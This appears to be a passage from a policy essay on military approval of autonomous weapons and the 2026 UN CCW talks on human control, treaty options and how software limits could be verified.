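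Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. This goes further than the American directive, which requires human judgment but states no such intention. The British phrase is about as vague as the American one, however, and JSP 936, which sets out how project teams should justify their AI systems, leaves much of that justification to the teams.

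In a 2021 position paper, China called for human control over weapons that use AI. It has not published a list like the American one of who must approve a weapon and what they must verify, so outsiders can't check whether it follows this principle in practice. Ukraine has simplified its approval of domestically made drones during the war. Its defence ministry "codifies" a new model, which allows the armed forces to buy and use it. Combat then provides much of the evidence that would come from testing in peacetime.

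### Does slow approval cost lives?

Supporters of faster approval argue that people die while a useful weapon waits for a signature. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The weapon would save lives if the military had it now.
2. The approval process causes much of the wait.
3. Faster approval would cost fewer lives through accidents than it saved.

The first premise is often true of defences against drones. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The Iranian drone attack on the American command post in Kuwait is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a quickly approved interceptor would have needed a radar that detected the drone.

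On the second premise, the department says that cybersecurity approvals for counter-drone equipment can take months. It hasn't shown how much of that time reviewers spend testing and how much a request spends waiting in a queue. Little is public about how long the senior reviews of autonomous weapons take. Other causes of delay are easier to document. Greenberg Traurig points out that programmes due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally can't start until Congress passes full-year funding, however fast anyone reviews them.

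People who want thorough assurance reply that untested weapons kill too. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are good evidence for this. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in exercises before the war, so testing had revealed the danger, but nobody removed it in time. GAO's survey of ten AI projects is weaker but more recent evidence. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. But the Patriot was an established weapon that had not been rushed into service. The third premise needs a comparison between weapons approved quickly and similar weapons approved slowly, and none of these cases provides one.

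Invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that the example battery would save two lives a month and that a full review takes six months. Waiting then costs 12 lives. If the review might prevent the battery from shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board, it saves more lives than it costs when the chance of its doing so is above

$$\frac{6 \times 2}{150} = 8\%.$$

The army doesn't have to choose between everything and nothing, however. It could field the battery at once with an operator approving each attack, and allow automatic fire only after the review. If the battery saved 1.5 lives a month in that restricted mode, the wait for the automatic mode would cost three lives instead of 12, and the review would be worthwhile if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing the shootdown. (This ignores the risk of accidents in the restricted mode, which the army would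 have to test for first.)

Hegseth's interim approvals could work this way if officials attach real limits to them and end them on time. He is also right to count delay as a risk. Cutting a month that a request spends waiting to be read doesn't reduce assurance, but anyone who cuts a month of tests should have to record the accidents that might follow, just as a reviewer who refuses a request now has to record the risk of inaction. The Senate's proposed store of records on failures and near misses would eventually make it possible to compare weapons that had a full review with weapons that didn't.

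## The international debate on human control

Governments can change their own approval rules when they like, and those rules don't bind an opponent. States have therefore discussed common limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a general treaty with separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

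The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by formally objecting. This gives each major military power taking part a veto, but any text the parties adopt also has at least the reluctant acceptance of those powers.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. In 2023 they asked it to agree on the elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether that would be a treaty or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised after each round.

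### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript of a meeting the following week, records the chair's summary. The elements describe the weapons, state that humanitarian law applies to them, require "control and human judgment" in their use, and include measures on risk and accountability.

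The description depends on what a system can do. According to the United Nations transcript of the session just before adoption, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The example battery would therefore seem to fit the description even when an operator approves every track, because it can also fire by itself. The battery could fall into a different category under the American classes, which depend partly on intended use.

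Delegations disagreed over the order of the words in "human judgement and control", the phrase used in earlier drafts. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, records Israel's objection that this pairing invites people to read it as continuous human control of the weapon. Israel held that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of control, while Portugal wanted control to be inherently human. Putting "control" first and attaching "human" to "judgment" makes it easier to count a technical limit as control. Under that wording, the battery's second computer could count as control because it controls where the battery fires, with the human judgment supplied by the commander who drew the boundary.

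The limits on targets, time and area are the closest to the bounded grants of authority that a commander gives a machine. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. The limit on the number of engagements was gone by the final session, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ireland, Egypt and Portugal asked for it back. Its removal was strange because a counter is one of the simplest safeguards to build.

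States also disagreed about whether all of these measures are required or whether they can choose among them. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" make safeguards optional.

The loitering munition from the discussion of expiry can reach about 4,100 km² under a 20-minute permission with no area limit. A force that treats the measures as a menu could choose the time limit, skip the area limit and still claim to have complied. Under the checklist reading, which requires every measure, it would also have to limit the area, perhaps to about 10 km². Someone could then find out beforehand who lives there.

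The elements cover testing in less detail than the draft did. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. It attributes the weakening of the text to Russia and the United States, among others. The chair's summary mentions legal rules, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But anticipating a weapon's effects seems to require knowing how reliable it is, so a conscientious tester would still measure much the same properties as the draft named.

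Delegations found it even harder to agree on the ability to intervene. One proposed edit would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system. Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody can intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement lasting seconds. That objection is fair for a ship's close-in gun but much weaker for a munition that circles for 20 minutes. Türkiye later put on record its understanding that control and human judgment, as used in the text, don't require constant direct control in every phase, and that a system may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised. No other delegation spoke against this.

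None of these elements is binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, even where the text uses "must". According to another United Nations transcript, the chair had already deleted one paragraph because some delegations found "shall" too close to treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

### The November mandate

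The parties met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ran into the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference did not agree to those talks, but agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend its legal form.

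Officials described this as an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference president explained that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the route to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She also acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

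The figures for how many states want a treaty vary because they count different things:

| Count | Who made it | What the states supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | ICRC | An October 2026 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, calling for negotiation of an instrument |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | Human Rights Watch, September 2026 | Moving to negotiations |
| 42 | Campaign groups, September 2025 | A joint statement that the chair's draft was ready for negotiations |

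The figure of 163 comes from the Red Cross, not an official voting record. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 votes in favour the previous year. A government also gives up little by voting for a General Assembly resolution, since the resolution doesn't bind it. The figure of 70 parties is more informative, because they make up about 55% of the convention's members. They could win a majority vote, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

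Some accounts describe France and Germany as supporters of a treaty, and others describe them as holdouts. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, reports that both joined the 42-state statement. A year later, France told the expert group that the chair's text "is not a treaty", that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, and that France could live with the text as it stood. These positions are compatible, because France was willing to negotiate from the text later and was describing the group's current mandate correctly. But a government can be ready to negotiate an instrument without committing to a binding one, and neither statement shows that France wanted a treaty by November. The joint statement is the best available evidence of Germany's position, and it leaves the same question open.

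### What each side wants

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans and a set of restrictions. One ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). A tank is normally a military objective until it is destroyed or captured, but a soldier becomes protected on surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. Recognising when this happens takes an understanding of behaviour that software may not have.

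The ICRC would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A farmhouse can become a military objective by use if a headquarters moves in, but it loses that status when the headquarters leaves, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the change. The restriction addresses this problem, but a weapon could still mistake a civilian object for a military one.

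Austria supports a treaty partly for clarity. It told the preparatory meeting that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing.

The United States holds that the law of armed conflict already governs every weapon, and prefers non-binding guidance such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. American delegations have long argued that more precise weapons can spare civilians, and that a badly drafted ban could therefore lead to more deaths. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the US delegation rejected "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The best argument for such broad wording is that the right supervision depends on the weapon and the place, which a commander can judge better than people who drafted a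 treaty years earlier. But "good faith" describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander can honestly believe that a badly tested weapon is safe.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it sees no convincing argument for further bans. It considers human control an important part of complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also expects these weapons to reduce some of the harm that war does. Russia wants to keep the subject inside the CCW and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Its position is coherent, since armies do organise control differently, but it would leave each state to judge its own compliance.

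Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. It objects to "digital dehumanisation", in which a machine reduces a person to sensor data and kills on the basis of that data. This objection is moral, so it would still apply if a classifier could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly, although such a classifier would strengthen the US argument and reduce the ICRC's concern about prediction. The agreed elements contain no ban on targeting people and omit an earlier reference to ethical considerations.

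### Does existing law already require human control?

The two sides are closer on this than their slogans suggest. The ICRC told the expert group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Britain reached a similar conclusion by citing Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which makes the people who plan or decide on an attack responsible for judging proportionality. They can't do that if they have no way to anticipate the weapon's effects.

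The law already prohibits launching a weapon into a city with no idea what it will attack. It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, and it sets no maximum operating time or search area. A commander who sends the loitering munition to search 4,100 km² has to consider the civilians there, but the law doesn't specify how large an area can be before the commander can no longer credibly do so. The Red Cross's proposed measures don't set a size either.

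The elements mostly restate these points of agreement. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution had already reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with humanitarian law. A ban on targeting people would be new law, because soldiers are lawful targets today. Limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would also be new law, because a requisitioned farmhouse can be a lawful target too. The ICRC therefore has to argue for these two rules on the basis of risk and ethics, since existing law doesn't require them.

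Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, has not joined Additional Protocol I. It said that in accepting the elements it did not concede that they reflect customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. States that say existing law suffices are therefore referring to somewhat different law, and a treaty could at least put its parties under the same text.

### Can anyone verify a limit that is in software?

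Inspectors can't verify human control by counting equipment, as they can with missiles, because the same battery can run in any of its modes. A 10-megabyte update takes 80 seconds over a 1-megabit-per-second link, so a weapon could have different rules within two minutes of passing inspection. States are also unwilling to open their software to inspectors. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, and there is no reason to think other weapon makers feel differently.

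Some limits are still checkable, because an inspector can test the behaviour without reading the code:

| Safeguard | A possible rule | What an inspector could do | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Permission lapses after a fixed time unless somebody renews it | Let the time run out, then try to fire | Whether a later update removes the timer |
| Area | The weapon can't attack outside a boundary set before launch | Simulate a flight across the boundary | How large an area crews choose in war |
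| Launch cap | A fixed number of attacks for each grant | Present one target more than the cap allows | How readily crews issue new grants |
| Release consent | A separate circuit must enable each launch | Send a fire command without the consent signal | Later changes to the wiring |
| Lost link | No new targets after contact fails | Jam the weapon on a test range | A hidden second mode |
| Target type | Only military objectives by nature | Show it other objects | How it reacts to objects nobody thought to show it |
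| Human judgment | A minimum time for each decision | Watch an exercise | What operators do under attack |

The CCW has done something like this before. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines sets an expiry rule with numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. The mines must destroy themselves, and at most one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. By the arithmetic used earlier for test flights, testing about 3,000 mines with no failures would support the one-in-a-thousand figure at 95% confidence. Russia, China and the United States accepted this protocol.

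A mine is simpler than a drone, and nobody can update it over the radio. The same expiry rule would therefore be most convincing for an autonomous weapon whose timer is separate hardware that the main software can't reach. Rules about target types are the weakest in the table, because an army could retrain a classifier that recognises trucks to recognise people, and the drone would look the same from outside.

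A state could lodge a fingerprint of a weapon's software with a neutral body before any attack, as an army can do for its protected logs. The fingerprint reveals no source code, and the state could use it after an attack to show what the software was. This helps only a state that wants to clear itself, however, because nobody can force the others to hand over the program for comparison. Where no state has an interest in releasing its records, doubts can last for years. Five years after the UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, outsiders still can't say which mode the drone was in.

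Weak verification is a poor reason for having no rules, though it is a reason to choose rules that inspectors can test. Nobody proposes to drop the law on unlawful orders, even though states also can't verify in advance that a pilot will refuse one.

### Would a treaty bind the states most likely to break it?

According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia obstructed tougher limits at the November conference by dragging out the talks. As long as the CCW works by consensus, Russia can block a protocol, and it could decline to join one that passed.

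Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as the states behind the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines did. Ahead of the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out procedural options in case consensus failed. More than 160 states joined the landmine convention, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. American forces nonetheless laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991. Campaigners attribute this to stigma, but the United States also had little need for minefields in the wars it fought in those years.

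In 2025, five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wanted the option of using mines if Russia, which never joined the ban, invaded. States are most likely to abandon a treaty that their adversaries haven't joined when they feel threatened. A treaty limiting autonomous weapons could face even more pressure, because autonomous drones seem more useful to armies today than mines do.

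The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the more hopeful precedent. It prohibited a weapon before armies had fielded it widely, and the major powers joined. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas several already depend on drones that can finish an attack under jamming.

LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though Ukraine would have the most to lose from a one-sided restriction. This suggests that support for rules is not limited to states far from a war. However, a protocol adopted by consensus would have needed Russia's agreement, so Ukraine was not offering to accept restrictions alone.

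A treaty can also affect groups that never sign it. The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals, as Anews reports. States that join a treaty could agree not to supply them. Armenia asked for rules on transfers and was disappointed to find none in the September draft. Even with such rules, components would be the hardest part to control. The small computer in Russia's V2U is an ordinary commercial product, and export rules cannot easily separate a module bound for a drone from one bound for a factory robot.

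A treaty would probably do little to restrain Russia in its current war, but it could be more useful to the many states that import weapons and would like a reason to insist on safer ones.

### Would a non-binding text change designs?

If the expert group finishes in 2028 with guidance instead of a treaty, the guidance will matter only if engineers design weapons differently because of it. There is very little evidence on whether they would. In its 2023 conclusions, the group already asked states to consider limiting a weapon's targets and the duration and scope of its operation. Russia's later V2U drones reportedly flew without any radio, which suggests that Russia, at least, didn't feel constrained. But the V2U isn't evidence of what other countries would have built without the 2023 conclusions, and few governments publish enough about their weapons to compare designs from before and after.

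Guidance could reach engineers through procurement. The UN disarmament office's description of an event on a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study treats procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people will work with a machine, review its legality and check its safety (UNODA, 2026). If a defence ministry copies "permission lapses without renewal" into a contract, the supplier has to build a timer, whatever the legal status of the guidance. A supplier that sells to several such ministries will probably put the timer in every unit, since keeping two versions costs money.

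For design and procurement, the wording of a rule matters more than its legal form. An engineer can build and test a limit such as "no attack more than 60 seconds after the last renewal", but not a phrase as general as "control and human judgment". The experts cut the references to design, development and reliability, the parts of the text a purchasing officer could have used most directly. A limit on use still implies some hardware, because a crew can't enforce a boundary with a weapon that can't determine its own position.

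Some of the missing evidence could emerge in the next two years. States could annex test methods for expiry, area and lost-link behaviour to whatever they agree, and report each year how many of their new weapons had passed. Russia might report nothing, but if the other states reported no design changes after several years, advocates of guidance would find it much harder to argue that a treaty is unnecessary.
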